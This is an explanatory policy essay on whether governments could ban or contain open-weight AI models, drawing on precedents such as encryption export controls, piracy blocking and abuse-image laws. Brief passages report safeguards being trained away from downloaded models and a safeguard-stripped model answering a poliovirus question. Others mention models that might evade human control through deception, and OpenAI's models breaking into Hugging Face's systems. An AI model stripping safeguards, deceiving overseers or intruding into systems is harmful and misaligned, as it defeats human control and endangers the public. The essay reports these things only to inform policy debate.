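# Could governments enforce hard limits on the distribution of AI?

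## What would a hard limit on AI distribution restrict?

A hard limit on the distribution of artificial intelligence is a rule meant to stop people from obtaining or using certain AI models at all. Governments more often take milder approaches to risky technologies, such as taxing or licensing them to discourage some uses, or leaving people free to use them and punishing those who do harm. The most similar policy in international politics is non-proliferation, which aims to keep a capability, such as nuclear weapons, from those who do not yet have it. Unlike a warhead, which is hard to reproduce, a finished AI model is a computer file that anyone who has it can copy.

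### Weights, training and inference

The models in question are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, including computer code and commands to other software. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, which help determine its output for a given input, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The largest published models have trillions of weights. The weights are expensive to produce, but the software that does the arithmetic with them is free to download, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

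Training is the computation that produces the weights. The weights start as more or less random numbers, and the developer feeds the model examples of text. At each step, the computer measures the error in the model's prediction of the next token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A large model is trained on trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. The weights no longer change, and the computer makes one pass of arithmetic for each token of the answer.

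Both activities use compute, meaning computing power or the specialised chips that supply it. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. They often count hardware in H100-equivalents, each matching the performance of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Many proposals for regulation set a training threshold, an amount of training compute above which the state would ban a run or require monitoring.

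Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running one, and most of the difficulty of enforcing a limit comes from that difference. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the finished model runs on a single cluster of only a few. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that the model just fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips.

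Answering a user takes far less compute than training the model. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active weight for each token. Moonshot AI's own description of its model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, so each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that appears in several regulatory proposals, would therefore be enough to generate almost 500 trillion tokens, and a long answer takes a few thousand. In ordinary use, the main constraint on running one copy is memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights at once.

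The file itself is small by the standards of a data centre. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte. Kimi K3, which came out later, is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and still fits on a portable drive.

A few chips can run one copy of a model for a modest number of users, but a company serving millions needs many more. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to sit in commercial data centres, where legal tools such as takedown requests are more effective. The asymmetry is therefore greatest for a small group with a single purpose, the kind of user that supporters of hard limits fear most. Barnett also warns that the clear distinction between training and inference depends on current methods and could blur.

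### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users reach the model over the internet. The developer sees what users ask, can refuse some requests and can withdraw the service. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. These omissions hardly matter for control, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

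Events in June 2026 showed that access to closed models is easier to restrict than access to open-weight ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access to its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so this single order led it to switch both models off for every customer in the world. At about the same time, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones on several tests. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* discusses both cases and notes that once a developer has released a model's weights, neither the developer nor any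 government can take them back.

### Four acts that a state could forbid

A government that wants to keep a dangerous model from spreading could forbid any of four acts:

1. making the model;
2. publishing its weights;
3. holding a copy of the weights;
4. running the model.

When a model becomes publicly available, these acts happen in sequence, and the state has to coerce far more people after the model is published than before.

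A ban on making the model falls on developers and on the owners of very large collections of chips, and there are few of either. It goes further than non-proliferation usually does, because it keeps the capability from everyone, including the state that imposes the ban. Barnett describes such a regime, in which states prohibit training runs above a threshold and gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. The scheme also needs verification, a way for each state to check that the others are keeping the agreement, because no government will hold back for long while it suspects that a rival has not.

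A ban on publishing a model's weights restricts the developers, who decide whether to release them, and the platforms that distribute the files, of which Hugging Face is the best known. Developers can still train a model and sell access to it. China's government proposed something close to such a ban in October 2026. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft covers exports of advanced models and that its technical criteria include 10^26 FLOP of training compute and two trillion parameters, a size that Kimi K3 exceeds. China's Ministry of Commerce said that the restrictions would not cover foreigners' access to certain AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so foreigners could still use such a model without obtaining its weights. The American order of June instead stopped foreigners from using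 models whose weights they had never had.

Theft complicates any ban on publication. If someone steals the weights and posts them, they enter circulation although the developer obeyed the law.

A ban on holding a copy of a model would apply to everyone who has downloaded it and everyone they have passed it to. Removing a model from a platform does not undo the downloads, as NTIA observes, and some releases never depended on a platform. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, which lets users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Barnett argues that possession is hard to police even when the weights have never left the developer, because training spreads many copies of them over many chips and saves intermediate versions. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a foreign inspector, and Barnett calls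 verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

The fourth ban, on running the model, would apply to three groups. The easiest to find are companies that host a model and sell access to it, which Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, calls managed inference providers. By Willison's count, seven of them were already offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot AI published it. The second group is users who run the model on their own machines, and the third is chip owners who rent out their chips without knowing what their tenants do. To reach the last two groups, a state would need inference monitoring, which means checking which models people run or what they use them for. Barnett writes that inspectors could either look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or confirm that chips run only models on an approved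 list. Both methods would have to cover every small cluster capable of running the dangerous model. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult, so he would rather stop the training.

### Three standards of success

Whether a rule is a hard limit depends on its aim, not its results. A licence that forbids military use of a downloadable model is not a hard limit, because it relies on the user to comply. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. A law that makes developers pay for damage is not a hard limit either.

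People who argue over whether a limit "works" often have different results in mind. The least demanding standard is that the limit makes access require more money, skill or legal risk, so that fewer people bother. A stricter standard is that it delays access by months or years. The delay helps if others use the time to build resilience, the ability of a society to withstand and recover from misuse of a capability that has spread. The strictest standard is that the people the state wants to exclude never get the capability.

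One rule can pass the first test and fail the last. Suppose that a week after the release of Kimi K3, the United States had ordered Hugging Face to delete the file and American cloud companies to stop serving the model. Before the order, customers could use the model for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the price Willison found at most providers. Afterward, they would have to find a copy elsewhere, obtain a server with eight expensive chips and learn to operate it, so nearly all of them would pick another model. The order would not even delay a laboratory that had already downloaded the file and owned a suitable server, and that laboratory could still give the file to anyone.

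How much this failure matters depends on the harm. Damage from fraud grows with the number of fraudsters, so a rule that drives away 95 of every 100 users achieves most of its purpose. But if a single user could start an epidemic with the model's help, the five who remain are still enough to cause one.

### Why some people want limits and others oppose them

The case for limits starts from capabilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. NTIA's report lists the main ones in its definition of a "dual-use" model, which comes from a 2023 executive order. Such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or evade human control through deception. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals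 away, with minimal cost and effort according to Özcan and colleagues. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, adds that a model that can do AI research could help produce a more dangerous successor. A state might therefore have reason to contain such a model even if it could do little damage directly.

Opponents answer that open weights already bring benefits, while the worst dangers are still hypothetical. Businesses and hospitals can run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to its developer, smaller firms can build on it, and independent researchers can examine it for flaws. In July 2026 a group of 25 companies, investors and foundations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged American lawmakers not to restrict such models. They argued that a ban would weaken competition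 and drive innovation abroad, according to The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* raises a political objection, asking whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest AI laboratories.

Companies on both sides have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the big companies behind the letter have business interests in open models. It also relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI, which face price pressure from Chinese models, were privately lobbying to restrict them, although OpenAI later signed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly denied supporting a ban. According to dri.es, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and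 wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* likewise opposes a ban, which it calls a terrible idea, and rejects any exemption for open-weight models from duties to reduce risk.

The dispute is largely over how capable a model must be before a restriction is justified, and how much evidence a government should have before it acts. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and recommended that the government watch for signs of heightened risk. It acknowledged that the evidence might appear only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous capability. If the model has already been released, a ban on making or publishing it comes too late, and the government can restrict only the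 two acts that are hardest to police.

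## Have states controlled copyable information before?

States have tried to stop people from sending, holding or using particular computer files. The closest precedents for a ban on AI models are the American controls on encryption software in the 1990s, the copyright industry's campaign against file sharing, and the laws against images of child sexual abuse. Copies survived in every case, but the bans still affected people, mostly companies and casual users.

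### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed an export licence to sell it abroad. For much of the 1990s, officials readily approved mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. That allows about a trillion keys, few enough for the computers of the time to search in days. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country.

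In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave owners of ordinary computers strong encryption. Copies reached the internet and soon left the country. The US government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann under the Arms Export Control Act and closed it about three years later, in 1996, without charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could lawfully take abroad and scan back into a computer.

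The rules did restrain companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave foreign customers a version with weaker encryption, because a business with offices and shareholders could not risk breaking export law. But foreigners could easily get PGP. Officials also proposed that encryption products include a back door so the government could always read private messages. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attribute the government's eventual retreat to court rulings and executive action. By 2000 companies could export strong encryption with little difficulty, and online shops and banks depended on it.

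Kapoor and Narayanan treat the episode as a warning against extraordinary controls on new technology. It is weaker evidence about bans on possession, because the United States never made it a crime for Americans to hold PGP and never sent police to look for copies. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions, so the information itself stayed legal.

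### Copyright and file sharing

Copying music without permission was already unlawful when Napster opened in 1999. Its users copied songs directly from one another's computers, but the company kept the central index of who had which song. A court order against the company was therefore enough to shut down the service in 2001. Later programs spread the index across the users' own machines, which left no single company to close.

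The record companies' American trade association then sued or threatened to sue tens of thousands of users between 2003 and 2008. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who fought her case, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. File sharing continued, and the association gave up mass lawsuits at the end of 2008.

Courts in Britain and elsewhere also ordered internet providers to block pirate websites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher et al., 2020) measured the results of three rounds of British blocking. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites and didn't use legal ones more. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, people who had used those sites began to use paid services more.

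Blocking many piracy sites at once made piracy more trouble than a subscription for at least some people. Copyright owners could call that a success because they wanted paying customers and didn't need to destroy every copy. This result depended on people having a legal alternative. Most users of a banned AI model would have one too, but someone who wants a model because it will help with a crime would not, and so would have more reason to keep looking.

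### Child sexual abuse material

States have tried harder to eliminate images of child sexual abuse than any other files. In Britain, a 1978 law forbids taking, distributing or showing them, and a 1988 law forbids possessing them. Since 1994, the ban on making and distributing them has also covered realistic computer-generated images, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

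Much of the enforcement relies on matching known files. Software calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each file on a device or platform and compares it with the hashes of images the police have already found. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a police database of millions of such files and a scan that checks a phone for them in about 15 seconds. The Act provides for border officers to make travellers unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect that the devices hold such material. In a small trial with travellers' consent, officers got intelligence they could act on from 70% of the 44 devices they examined. The scan cannot find images that are not in the database.

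Companies do most of the searching for child sexual abuse material. New British regulations require certain platforms to register with the National Crime Agency and report the material they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*. In November 2026 the regulator Ofcom proposed that social networks, file-sharing services and pornography sites improve their detection or face fines of up to 10% of global revenue (IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*, 2026).

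American technology companies send their reports of child sexual abuse to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It received more than 20 million in 2024, according to the National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*. The National Crime Agency, in Britain, receives about 1,700 reports a week and, with police forces, arrests about 1,000 suspects a month.

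Police also run joint operations across borders. In March 2025, German police, with Europol's support, shut down Kidflix, a video platform with about 1.8 million users. Investigators in more than 35 countries identified almost 1,400 suspects, fewer than one per thousand users.

The ban on child sexual abuse images has not made them scarce. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and works to remove them, confirmed 311,610 reports of them in 2025, 7% more than in 2024. A rise in reports may reflect better detection as well as more material, so we cannot tell from these counts how much would circulate without the ban. The ban does keep lawful businesses out of the trade and exposes participants to prison. End-to-end encryption, which hides messages even from the company that carries them, now makes detection harder. According to the factsheet, mainstream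 apps give offenders a level of secrecy they once could find only on the dark web.

Another British law outlaws files that people obtained legally. Since 6 November 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess certain pornographic images, including realistic depictions of strangulation. The Ministry of Justice treats possession as a continuing act, so people who saved such images before that date had to delete them (IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*). A government could apply the same rule to a model that people had downloaded while it was legal. However, Legal 500's *New Pornography Laws* (2026), published six days after the ban began, reports that the banned material was still readily available on major websites.

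### Britain's offence against image generators

The existing law closest to a ban on holding an AI model is also British. Offenders train ordinary image-generating models further on child abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also counted 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the National Crime Agency's *New guidance for parents and carers as AI-manipulated images of children* gives the number for 2024 as 13. Before the new law, Britain banned the videos but not the specially trained models that people use to make them.

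To fill that gap, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. The next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to include a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the accused ever generated an image.

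People have a defence if they did not know what the file was and had no reason to suspect it, or if they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. An internet company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. The offence applies to companies as well as individuals (law firm Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties*, 2026), and a director who consents to a company's offence is also guilty.

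The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the government is bringing it into force in stages. The first large group of provisions took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. On 25 August the official text still marked all three sections on image generators as not in force. They may have taken effect since then, because other parts of the Act did so in November.

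The offence depends on a model's purpose. According to the factsheet, it targets people who optimise models to produce abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. The same wording would do little against a general-purpose language model that could help design a weapon, because its developer made it for writing, programming and many other lawful tasks. To cover such a model, a government would have to ban it for what it can do, which would criminalise many people who hold it for innocent reasons.

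Even the narrow British approach needed an exception for research. Because it is a crime to create or possess abuse images, developers could not lawfully test whether their own models would produce them, according to the government's announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The new Act lets ministers authorise organisations to hold image generators for testing. A ban on dangerous language models would need similar exceptions for safety researchers, and a model could leak from any researcher who held a copy.

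### Is a leaky ban worth having?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, used these precedents to defend a ban on dangerous models in an August 2026 article for Tech Policy Press. He wants the United States to review the safety of powerful models and argues that the reviews will be ineffective unless the government can ban models that fail. He was answering the journalist Tony Peng, who had objected that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

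MacCarthy compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He writes that governments banned guns anyway, with great benefit to public safety, and that they outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people break those laws. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would find it as unattractive as stolen credit cards. He also thinks governments could enforce the ban against the platforms and cloud companies that most users need. He thinks the real gap is abroad, beyond the reach of American law. He would close it by cooperating with China, whose police already work with American police against child abuse networks, and by making safety rules a condition of selling models in the United States.

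His answer refutes the claim that a ban is pointless because some people will evade it. The gun example is the weakest of the three because guns cannot be copied, so each one the police seize reduces the number in circulation. Seizing a drive leaves every other copy of the file in place. Copyright and abuse images are closer precedents. In both, as with fraud, the harm grows with the number of people involved, so partial enforcement still prevents much of it.

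One objection is that this reasoning fails when a single remaining copy can cause a catastrophe. In a related argument, Kapoor and Narayanan call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They warn that if society has neglected its other defences, the damage will be greater when non-proliferation fails.

The reply is right only if each remaining user has a substantial chance of success. Suppose that 1,000 people want to use a model to cause a disaster, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If a ban leaves only 50 of them with access, the chance falls to about 5%. But if each person's chance is 1 in 10, the risk is still more than 99% after the same ban.

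The example is too favourable to the ban for two reasons. The 50 who evade it and keep access are probably more determined and more skilled than those who give up. The risk also accumulates, so a 5% chance of disaster each year becomes about a 40% chance of at least one disaster over ten years.

The real odds that an attempt would succeed are hard to estimate. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit organisation, who asked an open-weight Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model answered, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a would-be attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. If those obstacles keep each attempt unlikely to succeed, a ban that leaves some copies in circulation can still reduce the risk considerably, although the ban is also less urgent. If a model could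 guide a novice past the obstacles, a ban would be more important but less protective, because everyone who still had a copy would be more likely to succeed.

### How models differ from earlier files

The table compares a large open-weight model with the kinds of file in the three precedents.

| | Encryption program | Pirated song or film | Abuse image | Large open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
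| File size | Under a megabyte for early PGP | Megabytes to gigabytes | Usually a few megabytes or less | 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3 |
| Hardware needed to use it | Any personal computer | Any computer or phone | Any computer or phone | A server with eight specialised chips for Kimi K3 |
| Lawful commercial value | Very high | High, for the copyright owner | None | Very high |
| Harm one user can do | Hide evidence of a crime | Small loss to the owner | Grave harm to the children shown | Uncertain, possibly catastrophic |

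A model's size is only a modest obstacle to copying it. Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, which may deter a curious teenager but not a laboratory or criminal group.

Models resemble encryption far more than abuse images in their commercial value. Almost nobody defends the right to possess abuse images, so rival governments can cooperate against them and platforms agree to search for them. Models, like encryption, have millions of lawful users and large companies ready to lobby for them. A government that banned a popular model would face the kind of resistance that helped end the encryption controls.

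People also alter models more freely than they alter songs or photographs. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that users increasingly publish modified versions. A simple list of fingerprints would miss most of these versions, because further training changes the numbers in the file. Photo-matching software can still recognise a picture after small changes such as resizing, and a search for a banned model would need a comparable way to recognise modified versions of it.

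Gomes expects restrictions to push people towards unsupervised channels. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. That is weak evidence about a criminal ban, since an employee who breaks an office rule does not risk prison. File sharers did move as he describes when British providers blocked only The Pirate Bay.

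Hardware is the one difference that clearly helps a government. Anyone with a phone can view a photograph, but few people own a server that can run Kimi K3. Such servers are expensive and relatively easy to notice. This advantage does not extend to small models. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, takes up 4 gigabytes, about as much as a high-definition film, and runs on an ordinary laptop. If a model of that size became dangerous, police would have no unusual hardware to look for.

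## Can a model be suppressed after its weights are public?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still cut off most would-be users, but it cannot be sure of taking the model away from anyone determined to keep it. How much it can do depends on whether people get the model from a download platform, use their own copy, use a modified version, or go through a company that runs it for them.

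According to Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. Suppose the United States had banned the model the next day.

### Download platforms and mirrors

The first order would go to Hugging Face, an American company subject to American law. It could take down Kimi K3's page at once and use hashes to block re-uploads of exact copies. That would stop most people, because they would not look for the model anywhere else.

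A takedown order would do nothing about copies made in the first day. Tony Peng's claim that weights spread in minutes is roughly right for a well-connected organisation, because the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 take about 21 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second. On a home connection they take more than a day, so a very fast order would stop some hobbyists before they finished downloading.

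Anyone with a complete copy of the weights can set up a mirror, a second site that offers the same files. An allied government might take down a mirror on request, but a Chinese platform would have little reason to obey an American order. The United States could then tell internet providers to block the foreign sites. The study of British piracy by Danaher and colleagues suggests that providers would have to block many sites at once to change people's habits. Blocking has already failed to keep models out of China, where users turned to mirrors after the country blocked Hugging Face in 2023.

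People can get around a blocked site with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. With BitTorrent, there is no single site to block. To stop BitTorrent downloads, internet providers would have to recognise the file in their customers' traffic, which is a form of surveillance. Payment controls are useless at this stage because the download is free.

### Copies on private machines

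The ban would next have to deal with copies on machines that people own, and businesses are the easiest of these holders to reach. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes a letter of 22 July from the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. The letter cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of whom used open-weight models in their products. Young technology firms are probably more likely to use such models than most businesses, but the figure gives an idea of how many companies a ban could affect.

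Nearly all of these companies would obey. Their investors and insurers dislike legal risk, and any employee with a grievance could report a forbidden model, so the government would not need to search the companies' servers itself.

Banning a public model can hurt people who obey the law. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved sending them real attack commands. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts how the company instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that the company said would usually take days. If the United States had banned GLM-5.2, a law-abiding victim would have lost this tool, while a criminal attacker could still have used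 it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarises the general argument made by supporters of open weights, which is that bad people will get the models regardless, while good people can use them for defence.

Criminals use open-weight models. Ding and Anderson explain in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like these models because they can run them locally and change their settings. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. People who already risk prison for breaking into computers are unlikely to delete a model because it has become illegal.

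Police can seize the drives of someone they already suspect. A ban on possessing the model would also help prosecutors, because they could charge that person before any attack has happened. But police need a reason to suspect a particular person, and a copy on an encrypted drive in a drawer gives them none. Finding such copies systematically would require searching private devices on a large scale.

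### Modified versions

People who download a model often train it further on their own data, compress it or combine it with another model, then publish the result under a new name. A ban therefore has to define which of these modified versions it covers. The Atlantic Council article raises the question of how a ban on Chinese models would treat a model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative later hosted in Europe.

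Even well-known models can be built on unexpected ones. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, was partly funded by a government programme. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people who inspected its configuration files discovered that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Another model from the same Japanese programme is built on Alibaba's Qwen, as is Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model. Banning Qwen and everything derived from it would therefore outlaw the national models of two friendly countries, while banning only Qwen would leave the models derived from it legal, including any that were just as dangerous.

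The configuration files revealed the origin of Rakuten's model because nobody had disguised them. Someone trying to evade a ban would edit them. An inspector with both models' weights could still compare them, since light retraining changes most weights only slightly. The inspector can't do this when the suspect model runs on someone else's server and only its answers are visible. Comparing weights also fails to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. The new model can gain many of the old one's abilities without sharing any of its weights.

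Even the industry's defence of open weights concedes much of this. The companies that signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July letter against restrictions, acknowledge that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Some of the modifications are the very ones a government would fear: Hugging Face already carries thousands of versions whose makers have removed every safeguard, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

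### Companies that host the model

Most users of a very large open-weight model never download it, and instead pay a company that runs it on its own servers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer such a model, including Amazon, Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. Competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing, which is one reason the models are popular.

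Commercial hosting is also where a ban works best. Hosts have registered addresses, bank accounts and expensive equipment, and they must advertise to find customers. An American order could end lawful hosting in the United States within days. Customers would lose access to the model even if they had never heard of the ban, and few would think it worth buying their own servers. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, and large hosts are an obvious candidate.

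Foreign hosts could continue to serve American customers over the internet. Payment controls would help because hosting costs money every hour, which the host has to recover. In 2006, Congress required banks and card companies to block payments to unlawful online gambling sites. The same rule for AI would cut off ordinary customers and nearly all businesses from these hosts. It would miss people who pay in cryptocurrency and hosts that offer the service for free because a government or criminal group funds them.

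Cloud companies also rent out bare servers, on which customers install whatever software and weights they like. An order to stop offering Kimi K3 does not affect these rentals. To keep the model off these servers, the company would have to find out what its customers were running, and many of them pay for the assurance that it does not inspect this.

### What it takes to run a private copy

If the hosts closed, anyone who still wanted to run the model would need hardware. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). A common version of Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 13 chips. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so a user would need two servers. Their 16 chips hold 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 for working memory, where the model keeps its intermediate results and the text of each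 conversation.

Kimi K3 is larger, at 1,560 gigabytes, and needs at least 20 H100 chips, or three servers. The newer B300 has more than three times the memory of an H100, so one server of eight chips is enough. With each generation of chips, a model of the same size therefore needs fewer machines, and a government would have to watch for smaller groups of them.

Prices change quickly, but in 2025 an H100 sold for roughly $25,000 to $40,000, so 16 of them cost $400,000 to $640,000, not counting the rest of the servers. That excludes nearly all private individuals, but a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford it. Renting was far cheaper, at about $2 to $4 per chip per hour, or $32 to $64 an hour for 16 chips. The purchase price is therefore an obstacle only if rental companies refuse to serve the people the government wants to exclude.

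Compression reduces the number of chips needed. Rounding weights from 8 bits to 4 halves the size of the file, usually with some loss of quality. If the 1-terabyte file was in 8-bit form, the compressed version is 500 gigabytes and fits on seven chips, so one server is enough. Some models have less room to shrink. Kimi K3 stores 2.8 trillion weights in 1.56 terabytes, which is already about 4.5 bits per weight, so further rounding would probably reduce its quality more.

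Smaller models need no special equipment. A model with 120 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip or a good laptop. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes an Nvidia chip with up to 128 gigabytes of memory that can run models of about this size. More than 30 laptops with the chip were due in autumn 2026. Gomes adds that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, away from any monitoring by a cloud company.

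The arithmetic also depends on the user wanting quick answers. An ordinary server with enough standard memory can run a large model on its main processor, though much more slowly. Gomes cites a test of DeepSeek models by Dong and Wang in which graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast as ordinary processors. The ratio might differ for a 1-terabyte model, but a slow machine would be enough for someone who could wait overnight for a long answer, though not for someone who wanted to run thousands of automated attacks at once.

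### Do users give up or go elsewhere?

MacCarthy expects a ban to make a model unattractive to ordinary users. In Tech Policy Press, he adds that bad actors might also have trouble using it, because they would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law.

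He is right about ordinary users, who have other models to choose from and would gain little by breaking the law. But he goes too far when he suggests that everyone depends on the platforms and the big clouds. People can pass the weights to one another directly, and a company can buy or lease its own servers and, as the Atlantic Council article notes, avoid the large cloud companies altogether. The people most likely to do this include those the ban is meant to stop.

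Gomes argues that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative would leave everyone worse off. He says people would likely use forbidden models through informal channels, countries without their own computing power would depend more on foreign clouds, and customers would move to providers outside Western regulation. Activity would shift from places that someone can at least partly audit to places where almost nobody can.

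His evidence for this shift is thin. His most concrete example is a smuggling network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025. It had moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips under false shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that some buyers will break the law when a government restricts something valuable, but not how many others gave up. It also involves smuggled chips rather than users of a banned model.

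Gomes also points to the growth of Hugging Face and the popularity of programs for running models at home. Both happened while open-weight models were legal, so a ban cannot have caused them. They show that users would have alternatives, but not how many would use them. His survey of forbidden AI use at work also leaves the number of users unclear, because its 302 respondents were heads of cybersecurity reporting on whole organisations. An organisation with one disobedient employee could count as much as one with a thousand. Gomes offers DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that export controls cannot prevent capable models, but that case involves a developer short of chips and is little evidence of how users behave.

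The best available evidence is still the British blocking of pirate sites, which partly supports both Gomes and MacCarthy. Users found other ways to pirate when the blocking was narrow, as Gomes would predict, but some switched to legal services when it was broad, as MacCarthy would hope.

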